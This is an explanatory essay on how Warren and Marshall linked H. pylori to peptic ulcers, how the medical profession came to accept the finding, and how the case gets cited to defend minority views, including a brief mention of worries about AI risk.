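# Marshall and Warren's discovery of H. pylori as a precedent for trusting minority views

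## What Warren and Marshall found, and what the self-experiment showed

In the early 1980s two doctors in Perth, Australia, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee physician Barry Marshall, proposed that a bacterium causes most peptic ulcers. Most specialists doubted them, but later trials confirmed their claim, and the two shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. People who hold a minority view against the experts, such as that AI could end in catastrophe, now point to the pair as dissenters who were right. Philosophers of science cite the case so often that *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* opens with a list of authors who treat earlier ulcer research as inquiry "gone wrong". How strongly the case supports trusting minority views depends on what the two men had shown and when, which popular accounts often get wrong.

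### The acid theory

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach (a gastric ulcer) or of the first part of the small intestine (a duodenal ulcer). It can hurt for years, and it can bleed or perforate. Gastritis is inflammation of the stomach lining. It can occur without an ulcer and often causes no noticeable symptoms.

For most of the twentieth century, doctors believed that ulcers form where gastric juice eats through a lining too weak to resist it. Karl Schwarz summarized this in 1910 as "no acid, no ulcer". A history in Hektoen International describes the treatments that followed, from Bertram Sippy's 1915 diet of hourly milk and cream with alkaline powders to cimetidine, a drug that blocks acid secretion and came into use around 1976. Surgeons also operated to reduce acid. According to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory,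 2005), specialists argued about which drug or operation lowered acid best, while researchers studied how smoking, stress and social status affected acid and the lining's resistance to it.

The theory was reasonable. Acid does help cause ulcers, and Marshall still thinks so. In an interview with Joseph Walker, *The Discovery of The Bacterium Behind 5% of All Cancers*, he put duodenal ulcer patients in roughly the top quarter of the population for acid secretion, though probably still within the normal range. Cimetidine then seemed to settle the matter, because ulcers healed when patients took it. But if an ulcer needs both a damaged lining and acid to attack it, removing the acid will let it heal whatever caused the damage. Healing on cimetidine was therefore good evidence that acid was necessary, but poor evidence that excess acid was the original cause.

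The weak point of the acid theory was relapse. The philosopher Paul Thagard writes in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997) that acid-reducing drugs brought relief but no cure, and ulcers tended to come back. Doctors blamed an "ulcer diathesis", a lasting tendency to ulcers that the drugs did not affect, but this came close to just renaming the problem. Patients who took bismuth, a heavy metal that physicians had long given for stomach complaints, relapsed less often than patients on acid blockers. According to the historical chapter in *Helicobacter pylori* (2001), edited by Mobley, Mendz and Hazell, about a third of the bismuth patients did not relapse. Bismuth salts kill bacteria but are poor antacids, so the acid theory gave no obvious reason for the difference.

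### From Warren's first case to the Lancet

The account of how the discovery began rests largely on Warren's memory. In his Nobel lecture (*Helicobacter*, 2005), Warren dated his first case to June 1979, when a routine biopsy showed severe "active" gastritis, meaning that neutrophils (white blood cells typical of acute inflammation) had moved into the stomach lining. He saw a thin blue line along the surface of the lining and took it for bacteria, but his colleagues could not see them. He then tried a silver stain, which made small curved bacilli obvious even at low magnification. His colleagues agreed that the bacteria were there but doubted that they mattered, and challenged him to find more. He eventually found them in about a third of the gastric biopsies he examined. Medical students at the time learned that nothing grows in the stomach, although other researchers had seen such bacteria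 before and had not pursued the finding.

Warren needed biopsies from stomach lining that looked intact, but clinicians mostly took them from the edges of ulcers and tumours, where the sore itself disturbs the tissue. Marshall, who arrived in 1981 looking for a research project, could get the samples he needed. In a first look at 25 patients with the bacteria, they found ulcers, gastritis and scars but no consistent clinical pattern. They also had one man with gastritis treated with the antibiotic tetracycline. After 14 days his inflammation and discomfort had gone, but he was only one patient, with nobody to compare him to. According to Marshall's later account, a senior colleague, Chris Sanderson, told him to "stop buggerising around and do a proper study".

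The full study enrolled 100 patients referred for gastroscopy, an examination of the stomach through a flexible tube. The gastroenterologists took two extra specimens from each patient, both of intact lining in the antrum, the lower part of the stomach, and well away from any ulcer. Warren graded one for inflammation and bacteria, and the microbiology laboratory tried to culture bacteria from the other. Different departments coded the questionnaires, endoscopy reports and laboratory results, and nobody saw a patient's complete results until the statistician had all the data. The blinding was incomplete, because Warren also received ordinary clinical samples from some of the patients, mainly those with gastric ulcers. But a second pathologist regraded 40 slides blind and agreed with him on the presence or absence of gastritis in 36.

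Nothing grew in the cultures from the first 34 patients. The laboratory was treating the plates like throat swabs and throwing them out after two days. Over the Easter weekend of 1982, the technicians were busy with an outbreak of resistant staphylococcus and left a set in the incubator. On Tuesday 13 April they found small transparent colonies. (Warren remembered five days of incubation, but the published paper gives six.) In *Original isolation of Campylobacter pyloridis from human gastric mucosa*, Marshall, Royce and colleagues reported that they had grown cultures from eleven biopsies that April and May, and that most took at least three days to appear.

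Warren and Marshall's first publication, *Unidentified curved bacilli on gastric epithelium in active chronic gastritis* (1983), was a pair of letters in the Lancet. Warren described 135 biopsy specimens containing the bacteria, collected over three years, and reported that the bacteria were closely associated with active gastritis. Marshall described the cultures and suggested, in a single cautious sentence, that the organism might play a part in peptic ulcer and stomach cancer. Marshall and Warren published the full results a year later in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984). Of the 100 patients, 58 carried the bacterium. The ulcer and endoscopy counts below follow the table in Marshall's Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter Connections* (2005). His slide gives 77% for gastric ulcer, but 18 of 22 is 82%.

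| Finding | Patients | With the bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic gastritis (biopsy) | 40 | 38 |
| No inflammation (biopsy) | 31 | 2 |
| Duodenal ulcer | 13 | 13 |
| Gastric ulcer | 22 | 18 |
| Any peptic ulcer | 31 | 27 |
| Normal appearance at endoscopy | 16 | 8 |

Four patients had both gastric and duodenal ulcers. All thirteen patients with duodenal ulcers carried the bacterium, which is striking even in so small a group. Just as important, by subtraction, 31 of the 69 patients without an ulcer also carried it, so the bacterium did not cause an ulcer in everyone who had it.

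### What the correlation left open

Marshall had himself asked in 1983 whether the bacteria were "pathogens or merely commensals in a damaged mucosa". A commensal is a microbe that lives on its host without harming it. The table would look the same whether the bacterium inflamed the stomach lining or something else inflamed it first and the bacterium moved in because the damaged tissue suited it.

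The 1984 study could weaken some versions of the second story. When Marshall and Warren excluded everyone with an ulcer, the link between bacteria and gastritis held, so the organism was not simply settling in ulcer craters. They had also wondered whether antacids or cimetidine let it in by lowering the stomach's defences, but the questionnaires showed no sign of that. They argued too that they knew of no other disease in which bacteria and neutrophils were so closely associated without the bacteria being the cause. This is a reasonable argument by analogy, but a survey that examines each patient only once cannot show whether the bacteria or the gastritis came first. Marshall and Warren wrote that cause and effect "cannot be proved in a study of this kind", and they called the link to ulcers only probable.

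Warren and Marshall also had to explain how bacteria could live in the acid of the stomach. They answered that the bacteria mostly avoid it by living beneath the mucus that coats the stomach wall, where conditions are close to neutral, and in the antrum, which secretes mainly mucus. This was correct but incomplete, because it missed the organism's main defence, an enzyme called urease, which splits urea into ammonia and bicarbonate and so neutralises acid around the cell. The 1984 paper lists the bacterium as urease-negative. Other researchers corrected this soon afterwards, and a quick test for urease in biopsy tissue became a standard way to find the infection.

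A stomach infection could cause an ulcer in the intestine by two routes. Warren later found that stomach-type lining normally extends a little way past the stomach's exit and forms the near border of most duodenal ulcers, so the bacterium can infect tissue there. The *Helicobacter pylori* chapter adds a second route, in which inflammation of the antrum disturbs the hormones that restrain acid, so some infected people secrete more of it. On this account, acid is part of how ulcers form, as the acid theory held, but it is not the original cause.

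### The self-experiment

By 1984 Marshall, now at Fremantle Hospital, had tried and failed to infect pigs. The obvious way to show that the bacterium came first was to put it into a healthy stomach, and he used his own. The published report, *Attempt to fulfil Koch's postulates for pyloric Campylobacter* (Marshall, Armstrong, McGechie and colleagues, 1985, Medical Journal of Australia), refers only to "a volunteer". Marshall (2014), in a short memoir, *Helicobacter pylori*, explained that he had been embarrassed to admit who the volunteer was, and that his coauthors had at least watched him being ill.

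A colleague first took a biopsy, which showed normal lining. ScienceBlog's *In 1984 an Australian doctor drank a broth of bacteria* (2026) relays the details from the 1985 paper. Marshall fasted overnight and took 600 mg of cimetidine at eight in the morning, presumably to help the bacteria past the acid. Three hours later he swallowed a three-day culture, grown from a patient with gastritis, in 10 ml of alkaline peptone water. The dose, according to his lecture slides, was about a billion organisms. (The Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling* has him drinking beef broth.)

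During the first week Marshall noticed little more than a gurgling stomach. After dinner on the seventh day he felt unusually bloated, the next day he was bringing up mucus, and in the second week colleagues noticed that his breath smelled. The biopsy on day ten showed spiral bacteria and acute inflammation. By day fourteen the gastritis had largely resolved. Marshall's slides from two decades later give a shorter timeline, with vague illness from day three and the biopsy on day eight. The 1985 paper is more reliable because it was written within months of the events.

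He then took an antibiotic, apparently tinidazole, which the paper's index entry lists as a treatment. His wife had insisted, and by Marshall's account he would otherwise have had to "sleep under a bridge". The University of Western Australia's *Taking a risk to change the world* describes the antibiotics as "further proving" the theory, and *Publish or perish*, a journal essay, says they cured him. But Van Der Weyden and colleagues report that the symptoms went away on their own, and the inflammation was already fading by day fourteen, so his recovery isn't evidence that the drug cured him.

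### Koch's postulates, and the ulcer Marshall never had

The title of the 1985 paper refers to tests that go back to the nineteenth-century bacteriologist Robert Koch. In their usual form, the tests require investigators to find the microbe in every case of the disease, grow it in pure culture, produce the disease by giving that culture to a healthy host, and recover the same microbe from that host.

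The case was good for gastritis. The 100-patient study had come close to meeting the first requirement by finding the bacterium in 38 of 40 cases of active gastritis, and the Easter cultures met the second. Marshall's self-experiment met the third. His day-ten biopsy nearly met the fourth, and Weintraub reports in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* that Marshall also cultured the bacterium from his own tissue. One could still object that the experiment had only one subject and no control, and that his gastritis faded within two weeks, while patients have theirs for years. A second self-experiment partly answers the last objection. Warren recalled that a New Zealander named Morris gave himself chronic gastritis and took years to get rid of it.

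The third requirement was not met for ulcers, because Marshall never developed an ulcer. The first was not strictly met either, because four of the 22 gastric ulcer patients in the 1984 study had no bacteria. Such patients tended to be taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, which cause ulcers by themselves. In the 1985 paper, Marshall, Armstrong and colleagues proposed only that the acute illness might turn into a chronic infection that predisposes people to ulcers. Marshall also limited the claim on his Nobel slide, which reads "Koch's Postulates fulfilled for Gastritis".

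Popular accounts have claimed more than the self-experiment showed. Discover magazine ran Weintraub's interview under a headline saying that Marshall "Gave Himself an Ulcer". Weintraub correctly reports that he developed gastritis, but then concludes that his biopsy proved "unequivocally" that bacteria cause ulcers, which it could not do. The introduction to an Australian Academy of Science interview, *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist* (Swan, 2008), also dates the discovery that the bacterium causes ulcers to 1984. Marshall may have encouraged the confusion a little. The newspaper Dawn quoted him as saying he had planned to give himself an ulcer, though he added that he "only developed a temporary infection".

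*Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, a recent paper that rejects the bacterial theory, counts the fact that Marshall developed gastritis but no ulcer as evidence against that theory. This is weak evidence, because the Nobel Assembly estimated that 10 to 15% of infected people get peptic ulcer disease at some point in their lives. An infected volunteer would most likely never get an ulcer, let alone within two weeks. The same paper says that no one has established an animal model of ulcers using the bacterium alone, but the 2001 chapter reports that researchers had by then met Koch's postulates for peptic ulcer in the Mongolian gerbil.

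In 1985, there was strong evidence that the bacterium could cause gastritis. The evidence that it caused ulcers consisted of a close correlation, a plausible mechanism and some suggestive relapse rates in patients treated with bismuth. A doctor could reasonably accept the first claim and withhold judgment on the second. Testing the second claim required clearing the infection from patients who already had ulcers and waiting to see whether the ulcers came back.

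## How doctors came to accept the bacterial cause, 1983 to 2005

In January 1983 Marshall sent the Gastroenterological Society of Australia an abstract for its annual meeting, arguing that the new bacteria might cause ulcers. Thagard reports that the society accepted 59 of 67 submissions that year, but not Marshall's. Terry Bolin, the society's secretary, who rejected it, later compared himself to a manager who had turned down the Beatles. The rejection is good evidence that the idea was dismissed, because it does not depend on anyone's memory of how the idea was received. But a workshop on Campylobacter infections in Brussels accepted the same abstract that year, and the Australian society accepted a paper on the results in 1984.

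The Lancet's referees also wrote negative reports on the 100-patient study, and its editors did not accept it at once, according to Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997). Meanwhile, microbiologists who had heard Marshall in Brussels began finding the bacteria in their own patients, and their interest made gastroenterologists take the work more seriously. Microbiologists had no theory of ulcers to defend, and they could check for themselves whether the bacteria were present.

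*Nobel for stomach ulcer discovery raises questions* (2005), an article on the campaign site GMWatch, reports that Marshall compared himself and Warren to people in a small boat signalling desperately to an ocean liner, and that an international audience laughed at one of his talks. In *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, Kao (2000) also writes that the medical community widely ridiculed the discovery, but he wrongly says that Marshall gave himself ulcers, so he is not a careful source. The critics' own recollections are better evidence. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease specialist, remembered a 1983 talk by Marshall as "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard". David Forman, a cancer researcher, thought the claim "totally crazy" but worth disproving. Both then studied the bacterium and changed their minds, and Blaser became one of the leading researchers on it.

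Some of the hostility was a reaction to Marshall himself. Walter Peterson, a sceptical gastroenterologist, told Good Morning America that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia" and "came across as a zealot". Thagard found that even gastroenterologists who were very interested in the hypothesis disliked hearing Marshall push it at conferences before anyone had done the experiments to support it. The objections that GMWatch lists were also sensible. The samples might have been contaminated, the bacteria might be harmless, or they might have arrived after the ulcer formed. Marshall had raised much the same doubt in his 1983 letter. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* points out that the usual history of the episode comes mainly from Warren and Marshall, who had reason to remember the hostility because it was aimed at them.

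Thagard writes that the companies selling acid-reducing drugs "mounted no resistance" to the new theory, though some people also suspect them because they had a motive. Cimetidine (sold as Tagamet) and ranitidine (Zantac) were among the most lucrative drugs ever made, and patients who kept relapsing kept buying them. Two other drug companies, Gist Brocades and Pfizer, helped pay for Marshall's main treatment trial. The commercial problem was closer to neglect, because doctors could clear the infection with generic antibiotics in which no company had a proprietary interest. Companies therefore had little reason to fund trials, and researchers ran many of the early ones on money redirected from other projects. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council began funding Marshall's work in 1984, so Research Professional News gives only part of the story when it says that a sceptical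 establishment drove him to find other ways to fund it.

### The eradication trials

Marshall, Warren, the microbiologist Stewart Goodwin and six colleagues began the key trial in April 1985. They studied 100 consecutive patients at Royal Perth Hospital who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection, and published the results in the Lancet in 1988. They randomly assigned each patient to take either cimetidine or bismuth for eight weeks, together with either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors saw the laboratory findings. Tinidazole failed without bismuth because the bacteria quickly became resistant to it, but the two together cleared the infection in 20 of 27 patients. The table gives the results as Thagard reports them, and its last row comes from a 1994 follow-up study.

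| Outcome | Bacterium gone | Bacterium still present |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer healed at 10 weeks | 92% | 61% |
| Ulcer back within 12 months | 21% | 84% |
| Active ulcer at seven years | 3% | 20% |

These are large differences, but the trial had two weaknesses. First, the columns compare patients who lost the infection with patients who kept it, and those groups were not randomly assigned. Patients who lost it might, for example, have taken their pills more faithfully. Second, bismuth darkens the stools, so patients could guess what they were taking, and it may protect the stomach lining in ways unrelated to bacteria. Peterson made this objection to bismuth in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1991.

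David Graham and colleagues in Houston followed patients for longer. Between 1988 and 1990 they compared ranitidine alone with ranitidine plus bismuth and two antibiotics, tetracycline and metronidazole, and published two-year results in 1992. All 47 patients whose ulcers healed on ranitidine alone were still infected at the end of treatment, and Thagard reports that 95% of them had another ulcer. Nobody who had lost the infection caught it again. The trial also included patients with gastric ulcers, for whom the effect was almost as strong. But it could not resolve Peterson's objection because the combined treatment included bismuth.

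Hentschel and colleagues in Austria answered him in 1993 by leaving bismuth out. They gave one group ranitidine and the other ranitidine with two antibiotics, amoxicillin and metronidazole. Thagard gives the recurrence rate of duodenal ulcers as 85% on ranitidine alone and 2% with the antibiotics added. The 2% figure looks too low for a whole treatment group, because the drug combinations of the time usually left some patients infected, and most infected patients relapsed. It may describe only the patients whose infection had cleared. Even so, the gap is far too wide to dismiss, and bismuth can't have caused it.

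In 1995, Dutch researchers measured how much an acid blocker contributed to treatment. Bismuth and two antibiotics cured 83% of patients on their own and 98% when combined with omeprazole, a stronger acid blocker than cimetidine.

### Why relapse was better evidence than the self-experiment

Marshall's self-experiment had shown that the bacterium could inflame one healthy stomach for a couple of weeks. The trials studied many patients with ulcers and compared them with other patients. They also tested whether the bacteria caused the damage or only settled in damaged tissue, which the 1984 survey had left open. If the bacteria only settled there, killing them would leave the real cause in place, and the ulcers should return as they always had. But in most patients whose bacteria were killed, the ulcers did not return.

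Relapse was a better test than healing because the acid theory already explained healing. The physician Kimball Atwood reports in *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, published by Science-Based Medicine, that drugs that suppressed acid already healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% on placebo. The acid theory could not easily explain why a short course of antibiotics would keep an ulcer away for a year or more after it ended.

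Curing ulcers by removing the bacterium can also replace the step in Koch's postulates that nobody had carried out for human ulcers, which was to produce the disease by infecting a healthy host. Thagard argues that infecting a host is convincing because the investigator changes the suspected cause and sees whether the disease changes with it. Removing the microbe is the same kind of change, but Koch had no antibiotics to try it. In 1995, however, John Graham (no connection with the Houston trial) argued in the Lancet that the bacterium might be an opportunist that accompanies ulcers, and that medical bodies should not recommend eradication while Koch's postulates remained unfulfilled. By that standard, doctors would also have to doubt the accepted causes of typhoid and leprosy, because investigators had not been able to reproduce either disease in animals in a form resembling the human illness.

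When an expert panel eventually accepted the bacterial cause, it named the fall in relapse after eradication as the strongest evidence. Marshall's self-experiment, published in 1985, certainly drew attention, and the gastroenterologist J. Thomas Lamont told the Lasker Foundation that it was "really the turning point". It may have been for him, but specialists were still arguing about ulcers six years after it was published.

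### The 1994 panel, slow prescribing and the Nobel Prize

That panel met in February 1994 at a conference of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which regularly asks outside experts to settle disputed questions about treatment. The fourteen panel members had not taken sides on the bacterium. They listened to 22 researchers over two days, including sceptics who gave talks such as "Limitations of the Helicobacter pylori hypothesis", and then wrote their statement in private. They concluded that ulcer patients who carry the infection should take antibiotics, though they thought the evidence less complete for gastric ulcers than for duodenal ones. Thagard compares the panel to a jury, which is mostly fair, although Marshall, Blaser and David Graham sat on the committee that planned the conference. The World Congress of Gastroenterology had already recommended eradication for duodenal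 ulcers in 1990.

Ordinary doctors took longer. In 1996 many were still prescribing acid-reducing drugs without antibiotics, and some patients who had read about the new treatment had to tell their physicians about it. Tanenbaum (2005) writes in *Delayed Gratification* that most doctors took "decades" to prescribe antibiotics, and a page from Vanderbilt University describes the United States as particularly slow to accept the theory. Thagard gives some practical reasons for the delay. Many practitioners did not routinely read trial reports. Tagamet and Zantac made most patients feel better, while the early antibiotic regimens meant up to 15 pills a day and could cause nausea and diarrhoea, so even a doctor who accepted the bacterial cause could keep prescribing the older drugs.

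Marshall won a Lasker Award, a leading American prize for medical research, in 1995, and he and Warren shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine ten years later. According to Ahmed (2005), in *23 years of the discovery of Helicobacter pylori*, the choice surprised many people because the Nobel Assembly had preferred old-fashioned medical detective work to the basic research on its waiting list. In its press release, the Assembly praised two men who "with tenacity and a prepared mind, challenged prevailing dogmas". It was celebrating their resistance to the profession as well as their science, long after the dispute had ended for most specialists.

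### A closed profession or a cautious one

In the popular version, a closed-minded medical profession resisted the truth. The introduction to Weintraub's interview says that the medical elite were wrong about ulcers and "didn't want to hear otherwise". Van Der Weyden and colleagues list "the inevitable resistance of the medical establishment" among the hallmarks of revolutionary research, and the Australian Academy of Science's *Dr Robin Warren, pathologist* says that the "medical fraternity" at first rejected the discovery.

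Atwood argued against this version in "Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?", a 2004 essay in Skeptical Inquirer. He wrote that journals published the new hypothesis quickly, researchers tested it widely, and the profession accepted it about as fast as the evidence came in. His later post for Science-Based Medicine adds that the discovery could hardly have come much earlier. Doctors needed flexible endoscopes to take stomach samples safely, and these became widely available only in the late 1970s. Microbiologists also had to learn to grow bacteria that need very specific conditions. He also notes that medicine accepted infectious causes for Lyme disease, Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS in the same period. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because none of those diseases had an established explanation and a profitable treatment that an infectious cause would displace.

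Thagard's study helps to explain how the same specialists could reasonably reject the idea in 1983 and accept it in 1995. He uses a theory of "explanatory coherence", which holds that people accept the set of beliefs that fits together best. A hypothesis gains support from the evidence it explains and loses support when it contradicts or competes with another accepted belief. In 1983 the acid theory explained why ulcers healed on Tagamet, and the belief that stomachs are sterile counted against any bacterium living there. Specialists could explain the bacteria Warren had seen as contamination. Warren and Marshall knew from their own slides and cultures that they were not, and Marshall, who had begun training in gastroenterology only in 1981, had few beliefs about ulcers to give up. By 1995 nobody thought the stomach was sterile, and more than half a dozen studies had cured ulcers by killing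 the bacteria.

Thagard also ran these links through a computer model, which rejected the bacterial hypothesis when given the beliefs of 1983 and accepted it when given those of 1995. He drew the links himself, knowing that the hypothesis had been accepted, so the model is more a precise statement of his explanation than an independent test of it. But the explanation does fit the order in which people changed their minds, since microbiologists, who had less to unlearn, did so first.

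The dates mostly support Atwood. The Lancet published Warren and Marshall's letters within months of receiving them, and researchers outside Australia found the bacterium before the end of 1983. By 1989 there were well over 100 papers on it. The first eradication trials appeared in 1987 and 1988, and the World Congress recommendation came in 1990. The time needed to recruit ulcer patients, treat them and wait a year or two for relapses explains the eleven years between the first letters and the NIH panel better than stubbornness does.

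The popular version is right that a number of specialists dismissed the idea before looking into it, and by their own account thought it mad. Atwood's timetable also doesn't rule out that disbelief slowed the research itself. Even if acceptance kept pace with the trials, the profession lost time if funders and colleagues delayed those trials because the idea sounded absurd. Thagard's finding that government funders in North America were slow to see the bacterium's importance gives this some support. In Australia, public money arrived in 1984 and the main trial began the next year, so a long suppression there is unlikely.

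### What the accepted theory does not explain

The theory doctors accepted was more modest than "ulcers are an infection". Most infected people never get an ulcer, and researchers have tried to explain who does by differences in bacterial strain, inherited susceptibility and environment. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as aspirin and ibuprofen cause about a third of gastric ulcers, by Thagard's figures, which is partly why eradicating the bacterium cures fewer gastric ulcers than duodenal ones. A few patients get duodenal ulcers because they secrete far too much acid, much as the old theory supposed.

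A minority still rejects even the modest version. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* cites Hobsley and colleagues, who held that the infection does not cause duodenal ulcers but makes them resist healing. This could explain some of the trial results if small sores form all the time and persist only in infected people. Even then, the infection would determine whether a sore became a lasting ulcer, and doctors would have the same reason to clear it.

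## How the case is used to defend minority views, including worry about AI

Most people who bring up the ulcer story today want to defend some other idea that experts doubt. How much the story helps them depends on what they take it to show.

### Accidental cures that nobody noticed

Gregory Cochran, a physicist by training who moved into anthropology, argued from the case on his blog, West Hunter, in 2012 that doctors are bad at research and that other big medical discoveries are probably within easy reach. Ulcers were common, he wrote, and doctors had had effective antibiotics since the mid-1940s, so doctors who prescribed them for other infections must have been curing ulcers by accident for decades, and almost none of them noticed.

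A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, replied that accidental cures were much rarer than Cochran supposed. Doctors now treat the infection with two antibiotics and an acid blocker for a week or two, and a casual course of one antibiotic rarely clears it. Marshall's main trial supports this, since tinidazole failed there when patients took it without bismuth. (The commenter also thought the acid blocker essential, which goes too far, because the Dutch trial cured most patients without one.)

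Even a doctor who cured an ulcer by prescribing antibiotics for a chest infection would have struggled to see a pattern, because many ulcers healed on placebo anyway.

At least one doctor, John Lykoudis in Greece, found the treatment early. He began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. His story supports Cochran's argument because it suggests that the drugs of the 1950s were good enough to treat ulcers. But success in one doctor's practice, with no comparison group, could not show that the antibiotics were responsible.

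The commenter also doubted that easy discoveries stay easy for long. Once the ulcer case had shown that a chronic disease could have an infectious cause, researchers looked for other examples. A PubMed search found 195 papers on schizophrenia and influenza, and 84 on schizophrenia and the parasite Toxoplasma. Another commenter responded with the example of the Heimlich manoeuvre for choking, a very simple technique that thousands of doctors had failed to think of. Cochran is probably right that medicine still has some easy discoveries to make, but his argument doesn't help anyone work out which claimed discoveries are real.

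### Zollman's model and Palmer's study

Philosophers have used the ulcer case to ask how freely scientists should share their results. In a field called network epistemology, they study this question with simple computer models of scientists who learn from one another. Kevin Zollman published the best-known argument of this kind in 2010, starting from a study that had seemed to rule out bacteria.

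Researchers had reported bacteria in the stomach long before Warren. Microscopists had found bacteria in stomach ulcers by 1875, and in 1892 Giulio Bizzozero saw spiral ones in the stomachs of dogs. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, though their study was small and inconclusive. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined the stomach lining of 1,180 people and found no bacteria. He had used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. Freedberg and Barron had warned about this, and Palmer cited their paper. According to Zollman, Palmer's result convinced almost everyone, so researchers stopped looking for bacteria and nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected him.

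Zollman's model is based on a problem about a gambler who faces two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The gambler can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. In the model, the machines stand for two lines of research, such as looking for bacteria and reducing acid.

1. Each scientist starts with a random estimate of how often each method succeeds.
2. Each scientist applies the method they currently rate higher 1,000 times and counts the successes.
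3. Everyone revises their estimates using their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to.
4. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether the whole group has settled on the better method.

A scientist's belief about a method consists of two numbers, *α* and *β*, which work like tallies of past successes and failures. The scientist estimates the method's success rate as *α*/(*α* + *β*) and, after *s* successes in *n* new trials, updates the estimate to (*α* + *s*)/(*α* + *β* + *n*).

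Suppose a scientist believes that method A succeeds 25% of the time and method B 75%. She is right about B, but A really succeeds 80% of the time. She will choose B, and it will do about as well as she expected, so she may never try A. A colleague who uses A could show her that she is wrong. But if A has an unlucky early run and everyone sees it, they may all switch to B, leaving nobody using A who could discover the mistake.

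Groups missed the better method more often when their scientists shared more results. Groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, found it more reliably than groups in which everyone saw everything. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six scientists, and the more densely connected ones did worse on average.

Zollman then made the simulated scientists stubborn, by giving them starting tallies so large that it took thousands of trials to change their minds. Now the fully connected groups did best, because nobody gave up on a method too soon. Stubborn scientists in a ring often still disagreed when the simulation ended. He concluded that disagreement helps a field as long as it is temporary.

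This is a better argument than Cochran's for someone defending a minority view. It means a dissenter who is probably wrong can still be useful to a field, because they keep collecting evidence that nobody else would. But it is unclear how far to trust the argument. In these simulations the better method succeeded 50% of the time and the worse one 49.9%, which makes them extremely hard to tell apart, and later work has found that results of this kind depend heavily on such settings. The ulcer case was therefore important to the argument as evidence that real scientists had fallen into the trap.

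Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann checked that evidence in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*. If Palmer had ended research on the bacterial hypothesis in 1954, some researchers should have been pursuing it just before then. They searched PubMed for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcer, and could analyse 162 of the 184 they found. They searched these for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" and read each match in context. Only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other factors. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145 papers.

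A broader search gives similar results. PubMed lists ten papers from 1943 to 1953 that mention both peptic ulcer and bacteria, and thirteen from 1954 to 1964. These counts are weak evidence, because most of the first ten papers had nothing to do with the bacterial hypothesis. Still, there is no sign that a research programme collapsed when Palmer published.

Radomski and colleagues suggest several other reasons the hypothesis faded. Early researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not repeat their results. Edward Rosenow, for instance, thought that streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils reached the stomach through the blood, and he recommended removing the infected parts. That theory was discredited by 1940. Surgeons then found that cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, worked well against ulcers. During the Second World War, ulcers became so common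 among soldiers that many doctors attributed them to stress.

The study covers only English-language papers, most of them American, and automatic indexing may have missed some. It tests whether Palmer's result ended earlier research, not whether it made specialists harder to persuade in 1983. But it undermines the story Zollman relied on, and its authors think a replacement will be hard to find. They point out that when many people read a mistaken study, more people might also notice the mistake. Zollman's model may still describe something that can happen in science, but the ulcer case is no longer good evidence that it has happened.

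### "They were all wrong"

The simplest and most common argument from the ulcer case is that the experts were wrong about ulcers, so they could be wrong about the current question too, and the dissenter deserves a hearing.

Droz uses the case against climate science in *The Catastrophic Failure of Experts When It Comes to Consensus*. He writes that 100% of the world's relevant doctors, hospitals, medical schools and journals believed that stress caused ulcers by producing excess acid, and that none of them had applied the scientific method to the idea. He says that Warren and Marshall did apply it and proved them wrong in 1982, and that the scientific consensus on carbon dioxide is in "an almost identical situation".

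Droz's history is poor, since Warren and Marshall had no such proof in 1982 and the specialists had tested their own treatments in trials. But correcting the history wouldn't fix the argument, because Droz doesn't offer a rival explanation for global warming or point to an observation that the standard explanation fails to fit. Warren and Marshall had a rival cause, and ulcers that kept coming back were a known problem for the acid theory. Because Droz's essay has neither, one could replace carbon dioxide in it with vaccines or evolution and the argument would work just as well.

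People also use the comparison to support more sympathetic causes. In *Peptic ulcer and the discovery of Helicobacter pylori*, a post on a patients' forum, Wyva (2022) says that members sometimes mention ulcers as a parallel to ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). Patients whose doctors blame their illness on stress have reason to like the story, since doctors have made this kind of mistake before, though that doesn't prove they are making it now.

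Saying that a view deserves a hearing is also a much weaker claim than saying it is probably right, and people often move from the first to the second without justification. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in the LessWrong essay *Is my view contrarian?*, says that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones. He thinks honest contrarians should admit this and expect a neutral outsider to give their view a low probability, though perhaps one high enough to justify looking into it. To ask for more than that, they need to point to something an outsider can check. Marshall could do this by 1983, because any microbiologist with access to stomach biopsies could look for the bacteria.

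The essay *disciplined iconoclasm*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, compares expert opinion to the stock market. The market often misprices companies, yet very few investors beat it, because they can know that some prices are wrong without knowing which ones. Similarly, everyone knows that experts make mistakes. A dissenter has to show that they can find a particular mistake before the experts correct it, without making worse ones of their own.

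### Views that experts reject and views they ignore

No prominent argument about AI risk seems to mention Marshall, Warren or H. pylori. The case is related to these arguments as one of many in which dissenters turned out to be right and experts were too sure of themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, has used the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. About a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

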